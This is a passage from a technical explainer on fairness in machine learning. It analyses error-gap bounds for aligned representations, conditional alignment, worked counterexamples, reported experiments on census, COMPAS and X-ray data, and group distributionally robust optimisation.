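Alignment reduces D, which is zero when Z has the same distribution in both groups. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate D. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two groups' samples apart and convert its error into a distance, much as adversarial training does. J depends on labels from both groups.

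The feature in the earlier example is high for 60% of older people and 40% of younger people. It allows only four fixed predictors: flag everyone, no one, the high values or the low values. Their disagreement rates differ between the groups by at most 20 points, so D = 0.2. If 90% of people with a high value and 10% of people with a low value are ill in both groups, the best predictor flags the high values and is wrong about 10% of each group, so J = 0.2. The bound therefore allows a gap of 40 points, although the best predictor has no gap. J adds the two groups' errors rather than subtracting them, so a task that is equally hard for both groups still produces a large bound.

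Sampling error loosens the bound further. For linear predictors on 100 features, with unlabelled data from 100,000 people in each group, the correction in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem adds about 63 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence. The bound is more useful for identifying what affects the error gap than for calculating a limit on it.

### Zhao and Gordon's three terms

J mixes together two problems, labels that nobody could predict from Z and groups that need different rules. Zhao and Gordon separate them in their Theorem 3.3. For each group a, let rₐ be the rule that makes the fewest errors in that group, and let nₐ be its error rate. They state the theorem for the inputs X, but it holds equally for a representation Z:

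|err₀(h) − err₁(h)| ≤ (n₀ + n₁) + TV + min(E₀|r₀ − r₁|, E₁|r₀ − r₁|)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the groups in the probability that Z falls in any set of values. The last term is the share of people on whom the two best rules disagree, taken from the group where that share is smaller.

The proof first replaces the labels in each group a with that group's best rule, rₐ. The error rate of h in group a differs from its rate of disagreement with rₐ by at most nₐ, so this replacement changes the error gap by at most n₀ + n₁. The next step is to bound the difference between how often h disagrees with r₀ in group 0 and with r₁ in group 1. Replacing r₀ with r₁ in group 0 changes the disagreement rate by at most E₀|r₀ − r₁|. Moving from group 0 to group 1 with the rule fixed at r₁ then changes it by at most TV. Moving between groups first, with the rule fixed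 at r₀, gives the other term in the minimum.

Alignment can't reduce the **label noise, n₀ + n₁,** below its value for the original inputs X, because any rule that uses the encoder's output Z is also a rule that uses X. If the encoder discards information, the noise may increase.

**Distance between the groups, TV.** This is the term that alignment directly shrinks.

**Disagreement between the best rules** depends on what a value of Z implies about the label in each group. Alignment training doesn't measure this disagreement and can increase or decrease it. A closely related theorem by Ben-David and colleagues includes the same term, which they expect to be small in practice. That expectation is reasonable for email, since most people agree about what counts as spam. It is less safe for groups of patients, because a kidney reading that is typical at age 80 can be a sign of disease at 25.

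Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on census records, with income as the prediction target and gender as the attribute to hide. The table shows gaps between men and women in percentage points.

| Weight on the adversary | Demographic parity gap | Error gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 11.2 |

The parity gap nearly disappeared, but the error gap hardly changed. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to label noise and to differences between the best rules for men and women. That explanation fits their theorem, but they measured neither the noise nor the differences between the rules. They also didn't train a new classifier to check how much information about gender remained in Z, and a small parity gap in one predictor doesn't prove that the distance between the representations was small.

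### A coin with opposite meanings

Alignment can be exact, as in the following example. Let the feature Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability in both groups, so that no adversary could predict a person's group from Z better than by guessing. The label equals Z in group 0, where people with Z = 1 are ill, and 1 − Z in group 1, where people with Z = 0 are ill. Half of each group is ill, so the base rates are equal.

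| Predictor | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if Z = 1 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Flag if Z = 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Flag everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Flag no one | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The distance D is 0. Every predictor's two error rates add up to 1, so J = 1 and the bound is D + J = 1. The bound is tight, because the predictor that flags people with Z = 1 has a gap of 1. But the bound gives no information, since no error gap can be larger than 1. Zhao and Gordon's theorem gives the same bound, because the noise and distance are both 0 and the disagreement between the best rules is 1.

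Ordinary training could easily produce this predictor. If group 1 were 5% of the data, a predictor that flags people with Z = 1 would be right 95% of the time overall but wrong about every member of group 1. It would also satisfy demographic parity, because it flags half of each group.

A less extreme example has the same problem. Suppose the label always equals Z in group 0 but equals Z only 80% of the time in group 1, whichever value Z takes. Base rates are still 50% in both groups, and alignment is still perfect. Flagging people with Z = 1 gives an error rate of 0% in group 0 and 20% in group 1. No predictor has a lower joint error, so J = 0.2, and the bound again equals the gap. In Zhao and Gordon's version of the bound, the 0.2 now comes from label noise in group 1, and the best prediction rule is the same in both groups.

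Giving the predictor each person's group would eliminate every error in the original version, but it wouldn't improve accuracy in the milder one, because both groups already have the same best rule there. Any predictor that uses only Z and has equal error rates across groups in the milder version must be wrong 50% of the time in both, even if it makes some decisions at random. Closing the gap without raising group 0's error rate to 50% would require new information about people in group 1.

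### The joint error depends on the encoder

J in the bound is the lowest joint error available from Z. Because the encoder determines Z, J is not a fixed property of the task, and reducing D does not necessarily tighten the bound.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which perfect alignment makes it impossible to predict accurately in both groups. In group 0, the input is a number spread evenly from −1 to 0, and people above −0.5 are ill. In group 1, it is spread evenly from 1 to 2, and people below 1.5 are ill. Flagging everyone between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either group. Suppose the encoder adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones. Its output, Z, is then spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, so alignment is perfect. But the ill people are now in the upper half of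 the range in group 0 and the lower half in group 1, so the two groups' error rates add up to 100% for any predictor that uses Z.

Suppose H is the set of rules that flag an interval of values. Encoding then reduces D from 1 to 0 but raises J from 0 to 1, so the bound stays at 1. We can measure D with unlabelled data, but not J, so after alignment the unlabelled data no longer reveal the difficulty.

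*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) proves that no encoder can increase D or reduce J compared with the original inputs. This is because every predictor that uses Z is also a predictor that uses X, so encoding can remove predictors but not add any. Removing predictors can't raise the maximum disagreement between pairs of predictors or lower the minimum error.

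They also show that labels from one group aren't enough to tell a good encoder from a bad one, even when both align the groups perfectly. In their example, each person has two measurements between −1 and 1, and anyone whose second measurement is positive is ill. The two measurements always have opposite signs in group 0 and the same sign in group 1. An encoder that keeps only one measurement gives perfect alignment, whichever one it keeps, because each measurement is spread evenly over the same range in both groups. Either measurement also predicts illness perfectly in group 0, where everyone who is ill has a positive second measurement and a negative first one. In group 1, predicting illness from a positive second measurement is still always right, but predicting it from a negative first measurement is always wrong.

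In this example, the illness has the same definition in both groups, but the encoder that keeps the first measurement makes the groups' best rules differ. Evidence that a disease looks the same in X-rays from every group would therefore not prove that it looks the same in Z.

An experiment with gradient reversal by Zhao and colleagues showed a pattern consistent with this. They trained models on a labelled collection of digit images and aligned them to an unlabelled one, in four combinations of handwritten digits and house numbers. Accuracy on the unlabelled collection rose quickly, peaked in fewer than 10 iterations, and then gradually fell, even though accuracy on the labelled collection kept rising. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to differences in how often each digit appears, which they address in a separate theorem about base rates. That theorem gives no useful limit for the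 coin, where base rates are equal. Zhao and colleagues did not measure J during training, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from a growing joint error.

Fairness researchers usually have an advantage over domain adaptation researchers because they have labels for every group. Any trained predictor's error rates on the two groups add up to at least J, so labelled test data give an upper limit on J. But researchers can use the same data to measure that predictor's error gap directly, with far less uncertainty. With 1,000 labelled people in each group and error rates of 10% and 20%, an ordinary confidence interval extends about 3 points on either side of the estimated 10-point gap. If one group's labels are missing or unreliable, as in the hospital whose labels were worse for reports in some languages, the data can't establish J or the gap.

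### Mutual information, means and covariances

More recent papers replace D with other measures of distance. This doesn't solve the coin problem, because any distance computed from Z alone is zero for the coin.

Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-CAD*, a system for diagnosing strokes from video and speech, use mutual information:

worst group's loss ≤ average loss + β √I(Z; A) + γ

Here β depends on how quickly the loss can change with Z, and γ stands for "irreducible group differences". For the coin with groups of equal size, the predictor that flags Z = 1 has an average error of 0.5 and a worst-group error of 1. Mutual information is zero, so the bound holds only if γ is at least 0.5. In the milder version, γ must be at least 0.1. Like J, γ covers whatever alignment leaves out, and an encoder can increase it, so "irreducible" is a misleading name.

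The proof in the appendix of Sha and colleagues' paper ends with a bound that has no γ, because it assumes that the distribution of labels given Z is the same for every group. The result is plausible under that assumption, since groups with the same Z would have the same chance of being ill. The coin example violates the assumption, and without γ the bound would give the false inequality 1 ≤ 0.5.

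*On Demographic Group Fairness Guarantees in Deep Learning* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses the means and covariances of the features instead. Its Corollary 3.20 limits a group's expected loss to the overall loss plus a penalty that grows with the distance between the groups' mean features and the difference between their covariance matrices. For the coin, both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the penalty is zero. The corollary would again limit a group's error to at most 0.5, when the actual error is 1.

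The coin example doesn't meet Luo and colleagues' assumption of normal distributions, but the corollary also fails when that assumption holds. Let Z follow the same standard normal distribution in both groups, and let the outcome be Z in group 0 and −Z in group 1. A model that predicts Z has an average absolute error of 0 in group 0 and about 1.6 in group 1, or 0.8 overall if the groups are the same size. The features' means and variances match, so the corollary would wrongly limit group 1's error to 0.8. The theorem requires a bounded loss, but the corollary still fails when the loss is capped.

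The corollary fails because it leaves out the labels. Luo and colleagues derive it from a theorem that uses the joint means and covariances of inputs and labels. In the coin example, the covariance between Z and the label is +0.25 in group 0 and −0.25 in group 1, so the joint statistics differ between the groups. Auditors who compute group statistics without labels, which Luo and colleagues present as an advantage, would miss this difference.

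Their theorem has a separate problem when there are many features. It uses the square root of the difference in covariances as part of an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, and that bound can be too low. With 100 features, the distance between a standard normal distribution and one concentrated almost entirely at its mean is about 10, but the formula gives about 3.2. Their training penalty, which pulls the groups' means and covariances together, may still improve a model in practice, but only experiments can establish that, because the corollary doesn't.

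### What a small distance certifies

A small distance between the two groups' distributions of the representation Z, measured over all possible predictors, guarantees that any predictor using only Z flags people at similar rates in both groups. Guaranteeing similar error rates also requires a condition on the labels. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, and people with the same Z are equally likely to be ill regardless of group, then the joint distribution of Z and the label is the same in both groups. Every predictor that uses only Z then has the same error rate in both groups.

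When base rates differ, perfectly aligned groups cannot also have the same chance of illness at each value of Z. If they did, the overall share of ill people would be the same in both groups. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves that perfect alignment also forces a minimum amount of error when base rates differ.

A small error gap doesn't guarantee equalised odds. Luo and colleagues suggest that reducing the difference in loss between groups also limits differences in true and false positive rates, but a gap in one kind of error can offset a gap in the other. Suppose half of each group is ill. If a model misses 20% of the ill people in one group, falsely flags 20% of the healthy people in the other, and makes no other errors, its error rate is 10% in both groups.

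The Ben-David bound is most useful for guarantees about predictors that haven't been trained yet. In Madras and colleagues' example, a company sells a representation to others. If the company has labels from both groups and trains a predictor with error rates of 2% and 3%, then J is at most 0.05. If it also knows that D is at most 0.02, then no predictor in H can have an error gap above 7 percentage points on that task, whoever trains it. The company couldn't establish this by measuring only its own predictor's gap. A buyer who wants to predict a different label would need new labels from both groups to find the new value of J.

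## What does alignment cost when the groups' outcome rates differ?

Exact alignment makes every predictor built on Z satisfy demographic parity, and a predictor that satisfies demographic parity cannot be perfectly accurate when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon derived a lower bound on the two groups' combined error.

### A floor under the two error rates

Write π₀ and π₁ for the groups' base rates, and q₀ and q₁ for the shares of each group that the model flags. Zhao and Gordon's Theorem 3.1 states that if q₀ = q₁, then

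err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

The proof takes three steps.

1. Within a group, the number of people flagged differs from the number of people who are ill only because of errors. Each false alarm adds one to the flagged count and each missed case takes one away, so the two counts can't differ by more than the number of errors. In rates, |π₀ − q₀| ≤ err₀ and |π₁ − q₁| ≤ err₁.
2. Under demographic parity, both groups have the same flag rate, q. The distance from π₀ to π₁ is at most the distance from π₀ to q plus the distance from q to π₁.
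3. By step 1, those two distances are at most err₀ and err₁.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the base-rate difference. In the screening example, the base rates are 50% and 20%, so the two groups' error rates under any model that satisfies parity add up to at least 30 percentage points, and at least one of them is 15% or higher. The parity model's error rates were 22% and 24%, well above this minimum.

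In general, no higher floor on the sum of the two groups' error rates is possible. Suppose 50% of older people and 20% of younger people are ill, and a model knows exactly who is ill but must flag the same share t of each group, with t between 20% and 50%. It would miss 50 − t of every 100 older people and falsely flag t − 20 of every 100 younger people, which adds up to 30 whatever t is. The choice of t determines how the errors are split between the groups, and minimising the average error puts all of them on the smaller group. If younger people were 5% of the population, the model would flag 50% of each group. Its overall error rate would be only 1.5%, but it would be wrong about 30% of younger people.

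Real alignment is approximate, so the flag rates still differ a little. Adding the distance from q₀ to q₁ to step 2 gives

err₀ + err₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − |q₀ − q₁|

The difference in flag rates can't exceed the total variation distance between the groups' representations, so the inequality still holds if that distance replaces the difference. Better alignment therefore raises the floor. Zhao and Gordon also prove a version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closer to what an adversary's loss measures but gives a much weaker bound. For base rates of 31.0% and 11.3%, perfect alignment gives a floor of 19.7 points in the total variation version and about 1.5 points in the Jensen–Shannon version.

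In a later journal version, Zhao and Gordon describe the theorem as an "uncertainty principle" in fairness, but it doesn't prove that parity always reduces accuracy. If an ordinary model's two error rates already add up to more than the base-rate difference, the theorem's lower bound alone doesn't imply that parity would raise them.

### What happened on the Adult data

This was the case in Zhao and Gordon's own experiment with census records and gender, where the parity gap nearly vanished and the error gap hardly changed. The Adult data set covers about 45,000 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rate is 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under exact parity the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least 19.7 points. Without an adversary, they already added up to 27.5 points.

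Zhao and Gordon report the sum of men's and women's error rates and the difference between them, so each rate can be calculated. Without an adversary, the higher rate is (27.5 + 11.5) / 2 = 19.5% and the lower is (27.5 − 11.5) / 2 = 8.0%. The higher rate must be the men's, because men make up 67.3% of the data and 0.673 × 19.5 + 0.327 × 8.0 gives 15.7%, the overall error the paper reports. The same calculation gives the other rows. The last column is the floor for approximate parity, which is 19.7 minus the parity gap.

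| Weight on the adversary | Men's error | Women's error | Sum | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 19.7% | 8.1% | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 20.1% | 9.4% | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 36.0 | 16.9 |

The model's error rate was higher for men throughout, and the strongest adversary raised it for both groups. The gap fell from 11.5 to 11.2 percentage points only because women's error rate rose slightly more than men's. Women's error rate reached 12.4%, higher than the 11.3% that would result from predicting a low income for every woman.

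Most of the gain in parity added little error, though. At a weight of 5, the parity gap had already fallen from 18.9 points to 3.2, while error rose by about half a point for men and 1.5 points for women. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the parity gap by another 0.4 points and added 6.5 points to the summed error. The floor rose by only 0.4 points, so parity itself can't account for most of that increase. More likely, the encoder discarded useful information to beat the adversary.

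### Giving the adversary the true label

The main response to this result is conditional alignment, which matches feature distributions across groups only among people with the same true label. Ill older people should have similar features to ill younger people, and the same goes for healthy people. The groups' overall distributions may still differ because one group contains more ill people.

Madras and colleagues did this with a single adversary that receives the true label along with Z. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses two adversaries, one for each label value. In a screening model, one would receive only the representations of ill people and the other only those of healthy people. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to make both adversaries worse at predicting the group. Only the adversaries and the loss function use the label, so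 the finished model doesn't need it as an input.

An adversary that knows the label can often guess the group without looking at Z. In the screening example, 50 of the 70 ill people are older, so guessing "older" for every ill person is right 71% of the time. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, show that this does no harm. The best adversary's average loss is

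H(A | Y) − I(A; Z | Y)

The first term is the loss of an adversary given only the label. In the screening example it is 0.642, compared with 0.693 for an adversary given no information. The encoder can't change this term. The second term is the information about the group that Z adds to the label, and the encoder raises the adversary's loss by reducing this term to zero.

A perfect predictor passes this test. If Z is the true label, every ill person has Z = 1 and every healthy person has Z = 0 in both groups, so Z gives neither adversary any information about age group. An adversary without the label could use Z to help predict age group, because 50% of older people and 20% of younger people have Z = 1, and training would penalise the encoder for this.

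Under exact conditional alignment, every predictor built on Z satisfies equalised odds. The parity gap is then the base-rate difference multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. For the odds model, that is 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.21, which matches the gap between its flag rates. The parity gap therefore never exceeds the base-rate difference, as Zhao and colleagues prove.

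They also write that the floor under the summed error "vanishes", but it reaches zero only for a perfect model. For other models, it shrinks to the difference in base rates multiplied by the sum of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of ill people the model misses). For the odds model, the floor is 9 points rather than 30.

### How large an error gap remains

Equalised odds can still leave an error gap when base rates differ. Zhao and colleagues bound its size:

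|err₀ − err₁| ≤ |π₀ − π₁| × (FPR + FNR) + 2 × EO

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates for both groups combined. The paper calls their sum the balanced error rate, although most authors use that name for their average. EO is the equalised odds gap, which is either the difference between the groups' false positive rates or the difference between their false negative rates, whichever is larger.

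A group's error rate is its base rate times its false negative rate, plus the remaining fraction of the group times its false positive rate. In the proof, replacing each group's false negative and false positive rates with the pooled ones changes the error gap by at most EO for each type of error, hence the factor of 2. The groups then differ only in their base rates, which gives the first term.

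When equalised odds holds exactly, Zhao and colleagues give a formula in place of the bound:

|err₀ − err₁| = |π₀ − π₁| × |FPR − FNR|

For the odds model, this gap is 0.30 × |0.10 − 0.20|, or 3 points, which matches its error rates of 15% and 12% and is below the 9 points the bound allows. So a model can satisfy equalised odds and also have equal error rates if the share of ill people it misses equals the share of healthy people it falsely flags.

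Reaching that point isn't necessarily an improvement. If both error rates were 15% in both groups, the model would be wrong about 15% of people in each group. Compared with the odds model, it would be no more accurate for older people and would make three more errors per 100 younger people.

Equalised odds limits the error rate of the worst-served group. It requires all groups to have the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate. Each group's error rate is a weighted average of these two rates, so it can't exceed the larger one, whatever the group's base rate.

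Because the bound contains FPR + FNR, Zhao and colleagues also changed the label loss. They weighted each example by the inverse of its label's frequency, so that the error rates on rare and common labels count equally. About a quarter of people in the Adult data earn above the threshold, so each high earner counts roughly three times as much as a low earner.

Zhao and colleagues tested the full method, a version without the reweighted label loss, Madras and colleagues' method, and plain alignment, which ignores labels. On Adult, all three methods designed for equalised odds made the equalised odds gap small, but only the full method greatly reduced the error gap. At the highest adversary weight tested, 1,000, the error gap was close to zero with the full method and around 12 points with the other methods. Accuracy fell, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the reweighted loss. Judging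 by the formula, the error gap probably closed because a model trained mostly on low earners tends to miss high earners, and the new weights reduce those misses but add false alarms until the two rates are similar.

The results were better on COMPAS, a data set of about 6,000 US criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. The base rate is 40.0% for white defendants and 52.9% for Black defendants. The two labels are almost equally common overall, so the reweighting changes little. The full method narrowed the error gap, and as the adversary's weight rose, it lost less accuracy than the other alignment methods.

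### When the outcome is a number

Chi and colleagues extended the approach to regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as a patient's medical costs. They measure error by the average squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Their version of the floor is

err₀ + err₁ ≥ ½ × (W(Y) − W(Ŷ))²

where W(Y) is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' true outcomes and W(Ŷ) is the distance between their predicted outcomes. The floor is zero if W(Ŷ) is the larger. Suppose one group's medical costs are $4,000 higher across the board, and a model gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. The squared errors then add up to at least 8 million, so in one group the typical (root-mean-square) error is at least $2,000. As before, that is half the difference between the groups.

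Their upper bound assumes that outcomes and predictions lie between −M and M:

|err₀ − err₁| ≤ 8M² × TV(Y) + 3M × D

TV(Y) is the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions, which training can't change. D is the gap between the groups' average predictions for people with the same true outcome, averaged over the outcomes of whichever group gives the smaller result. The constants are large. Chi and colleagues also ran their method on Adult, treating income as a number, either 0 or 1. The first term there is about 1.6, even though no squared error can exceed 1.

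The bound is also wrong as stated, because matching average predictions isn't enough to limit the error gap. Suppose everyone's true outcome is 0.5. The model predicts 0.5 for everybody in group 0, and predicts 0 for half of group 1 and 1 for the other half. Both terms of the bound are zero, but the average squared error is 0 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1. The proof wrongly assumes that equal average predictions imply equal average squared predictions. Conditional alignment avoids this problem because it matches the whole distribution of predictions at each true outcome. If it is exact, the error gap can't exceed TV(Y) times the largest possible squared error, a limit of about 0.2 on Adult.

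A numerical outcome can take too many values for each to have its own adversary, so Chi and colleagues give one adversary both Z and the true outcome Y. Their first version, CENet, uses the usual cross-entropy loss, for which the information formula above holds. Their second, WassersteinNet, minimises the Wasserstein distance between the groups' joint distributions of Z and Y.

When outcome rates differ between groups, WassersteinNet's penalty favours a useless representation over a perfect one. In the screening example with Z equal to the label, turning the older group's distribution into the younger group's means moving 30% of people from (1, 1) to (0, 0), a distance of 2 each, or 0.6 in total. If Z were the same for everybody, only the label would have to move, and the total would be 0.3. Only the prediction loss counteracts this effect. Chi and colleagues' theorem that minimising this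 distance produces conditional alignment can be relied on only when the outcome distributions match.

WassersteinNet nevertheless did better than CENet in Chi and colleagues' experiments, which covered five data sets with ten random starts each. WassersteinNet reduced the error gap on all five, while CENet failed to reduce it on Adult, on a data set of crime rates in US communities and on a data set of medical insurance costs. CENet also lost considerable accuracy on the first two of these. Chi and colleagues attribute its failures to unstable adversarial training. On four of the five data sets, their methods offered a better trade-off between accuracy and the error gap than two earlier methods for fair regression. On the fifth, which involved predicting law students' grades, closing the gap greatly reduced accuracy.

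The insurance result is weak evidence. Chi and colleagues cut the insurance data to 331 women and 33 men to imitate a small, unbalanced data set, then held back 30% for testing, which left only about ten men on whom to measure the error.

### Plain and conditional alignment compared

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared plain and conditional alignment on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. In the runs shown here, they widened the base-rate difference by removing half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate in the tabular data, and from women in the X-ray data. They aligned the groups with Fair Normalizing Flows, which uses explicit estimates of each group's distribution instead of an adversary. The table gives ranking accuracy (AUC) and the equalised odds gap in percentage points for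 ordinary training, plain alignment and conditional alignment.

| Task | AUC: ordinary | AUC: plain | AUC: conditional | Odds gap: ordinary | Odds gap: plain | Odds gap: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| US community crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
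| COMPAS | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-ray: oedema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Conditional alignment kept nearly all of the ranking accuracy and gave the smallest odds gap on six of the seven tasks. Plain alignment cut the parity gap to 5 points or less on every task, as intended, but it lowered AUC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the five tables and widened the odds gap on four of them.

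On the X-rays, plain alignment barely reduced performance and narrowed the odds gap. Those encoders were only partly aligned, since new classifiers could still predict a patient's sex from the representation with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier reports of success with alignment may also be due to partial alignment, and that removing some of the group information helps where removing all of it would hurt. The X-ray results fit this idea, but the experiment doesn't rule out other differences between images and tables as the cause.

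*FairNet* (2025) aims for conditional alignment without modelling whole distributions. It uses a contrastive loss that pulls the representation of a minority-group member towards that of a majority-group member with the same label.

### What conditional alignment still requires

Conditional alignment needs enough examples of each label in each group. With two labels, it compares four sets of people, while plain alignment compares two. Of the roughly 45,000 people in the Adult data, 1,669 are women with high incomes. A training batch of 512 people, the size used by both Zhao and colleagues and Chi and colleagues, contains about 19 of these women on average, and they are the only examples of women that the adversary for high earners gets from that batch. In Parikh and colleagues' comparison, the one failure was on community crime, where one combination of group and label had fewer than 80 examples.

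Conditional alignment can also penalise a perfect predictor if the labels are wrong. Suppose a clinic had recorded 5 of the 20 ill younger people as healthy. Among people labelled healthy, an accurate representation would then mark 5 of 85 younger people as ill and no older people. The adversary could use that difference to tell the groups apart, so training would push the encoder to hide real illness in the younger group.

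Patients with the same label may also differ in important ways. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. When the groups' representations are matched among ill patients, a severe case in one group gets the same Z as a milder case in the other, and a doctor can no longer read severity from the model's output.

Even with perfect labels, the same score corresponds to different odds of illness in different groups. Under exact conditional alignment, a group's odds of illness at any value of Z equal its overall odds multiplied by a factor that is the same for both groups. In the screening example, the overall odds are 1 to 1 for older people and 1 to 4 for younger people. An older person therefore has four times the odds of illness of a younger person with the same Z, but a predictor that uses only Z must give both the same score. Among the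 people the odds model flags, 40 of the 45 older people are ill (89%), compared with 16 of the 24 younger people (67%).

Parikh and colleagues measured this drawback by computing how far each group's average predicted risk was from its actual rate, then taking the difference between the groups. On the Adult dataset, that difference was 2 points with ordinary training, 15 with conditional alignment and 23 with plain alignment. A user who knows the patient's group can correct the scores, but then the model's output depends on group membership after all.

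### Equalising the base rates first

Zhao and Gordon suggest another way to avoid the floor, by weighting the examples so that the groups' base rates match while training the encoder. In the screening example, counting each ill younger person four times gives 80 ill and 80 healthy younger people, so the weighted base rate is 50% in both groups. Plain alignment on the weighted data then no longer conflicts with a perfect predictor.

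They propose this for future work and don't test it. The weights make the small-sample problem worse, because 20 people now count as 80, and the real base rates stay the same. Parikh and colleagues tried something similar by removing training examples until the base rates matched. When they tested on data with increasingly unequal base rates, the parity gap under plain alignment grew from 2 points to 19. A perfect model's parity gap would grow too, so the growth isn't a fault in itself. But it means an organisation that needs demographic parity once its model is in use can't get it by reweighting the training data, and the original floor still applies.

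## How does training for the worst-off group work, and what does it guarantee?

Alignment changes the representation, and smaller error gaps follow only if the labels meet certain conditions. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, works on the losses themselves. It trains the whole model, encoder and predictor together, to solve

min over θ, max over groups g: L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g. In ordinary training, by contrast, each group counts in proportion to its size.

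The name comes from another way of writing the same objective. Suppose the people who will use the model could be any mixture of the groups, with shares q_g that add up to 1. Preparing for the least favourable mixture means solving

min over θ, max over q: Σ q_g L_g(θ)

Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, explain why this maximum falls on a single group. For a fixed model, the sum is linear in the shares, so it is highest when one group has a share of 1. The sum is a weighted average, which can't exceed its largest term. The ordinary screening model is wrong for 6% of older people and 20% of younger people, so its error rate in a mixed population lies between those figures and reaches 20% only if everyone is younger.

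### Updating the weights

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) keep a running weight for each group. They found that an earlier method, which trained on whichever group was currently worst, was sometimes unstable. A training step, written for all groups at once, goes as follows.

1. The software computes each group's average loss, L_g, on a batch of training examples.
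2. It multiplies each group's weight, q_g, by e^(η L_g), where the step size η sets how quickly the weights react.
3. It divides the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It moves the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, their weights both start at 0.5, and η is 1. The multipliers are e^0.2 = 1.22 and e^0.6 = 1.82, so the weights become 0.61 and 0.91, which are then rescaled to 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stay the same, a second update gives 0.31 and 0.69, and after ten updates the second group has 98% of the weight.

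In real training, the second group's loss usually falls as its weight grows, and the first group's may rise. The weights settle when the two losses are equal, or they keep moving towards the second group if its loss can't fall any further. The method requires everyone's group label during training, but the finished model doesn't take the group as an input. Sagawa and colleagues report that the method adds less than 5% to the running time.

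### What theory guarantees

For simple models, updates of this kind provably find the best worst-group loss. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, study a version that draws one new example from every group at each step. After T steps with G groups, the worst group's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by an amount of order

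√(log G / T)

Taking four times as many steps halves the excess, while going from 2 groups to 20 only about doubles it. The proof requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which means roughly that it has a single valley, as in linear and logistic regression. The losses, gradients and parameters must also be bounded. The bound that Sagawa and colleagues prove for their own algorithm depends on T in the same way but has an additional factor of G.

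In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) retrain the model from scratch in every round, using the current group weights. With G groups, after ln G / (2ε²) rounds, their worst-group loss is within ε of the lowest possible. For ε = 0.05, that takes 139 rounds with 2 groups and 600 with 20. The guarantee assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of the weighted loss. Software can do this for linear regression, but no efficient method does it for classification errors.

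The algorithm returns a randomised model, which picks one of the trained models at random for each person. Randomising can help the worst-off group. If one model has error rates of 10% and 30% in two groups and another has 30% and 10%, choosing between them by coin toss gives both groups an expected error rate of 20%. But two identical patients can then receive different diagnoses.

### How much data the worst group needs

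Theorists of multi-distribution learning study how many people a project must collect data from, which convergence does not determine. Their answers depend on the VC dimension, d, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 99 features, d is 100.

Learning one group to within ε takes on the order of d/ε² examples, so learning G groups separately takes Gd/ε². *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that (d + G)/ε² examples are enough for a shared model, apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and 10 groups, this cuts the requirement from 1,000/ε² to 110/ε².

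That saving requires that the algorithm can choose, during training, which group to collect the next example from, and that its output is a randomised model. An algorithm that has to return one fixed model from the class can need on the order of Gd/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) notes that this larger requirement also applies when the data has already been collected, as when a hospital trains on its own archive.

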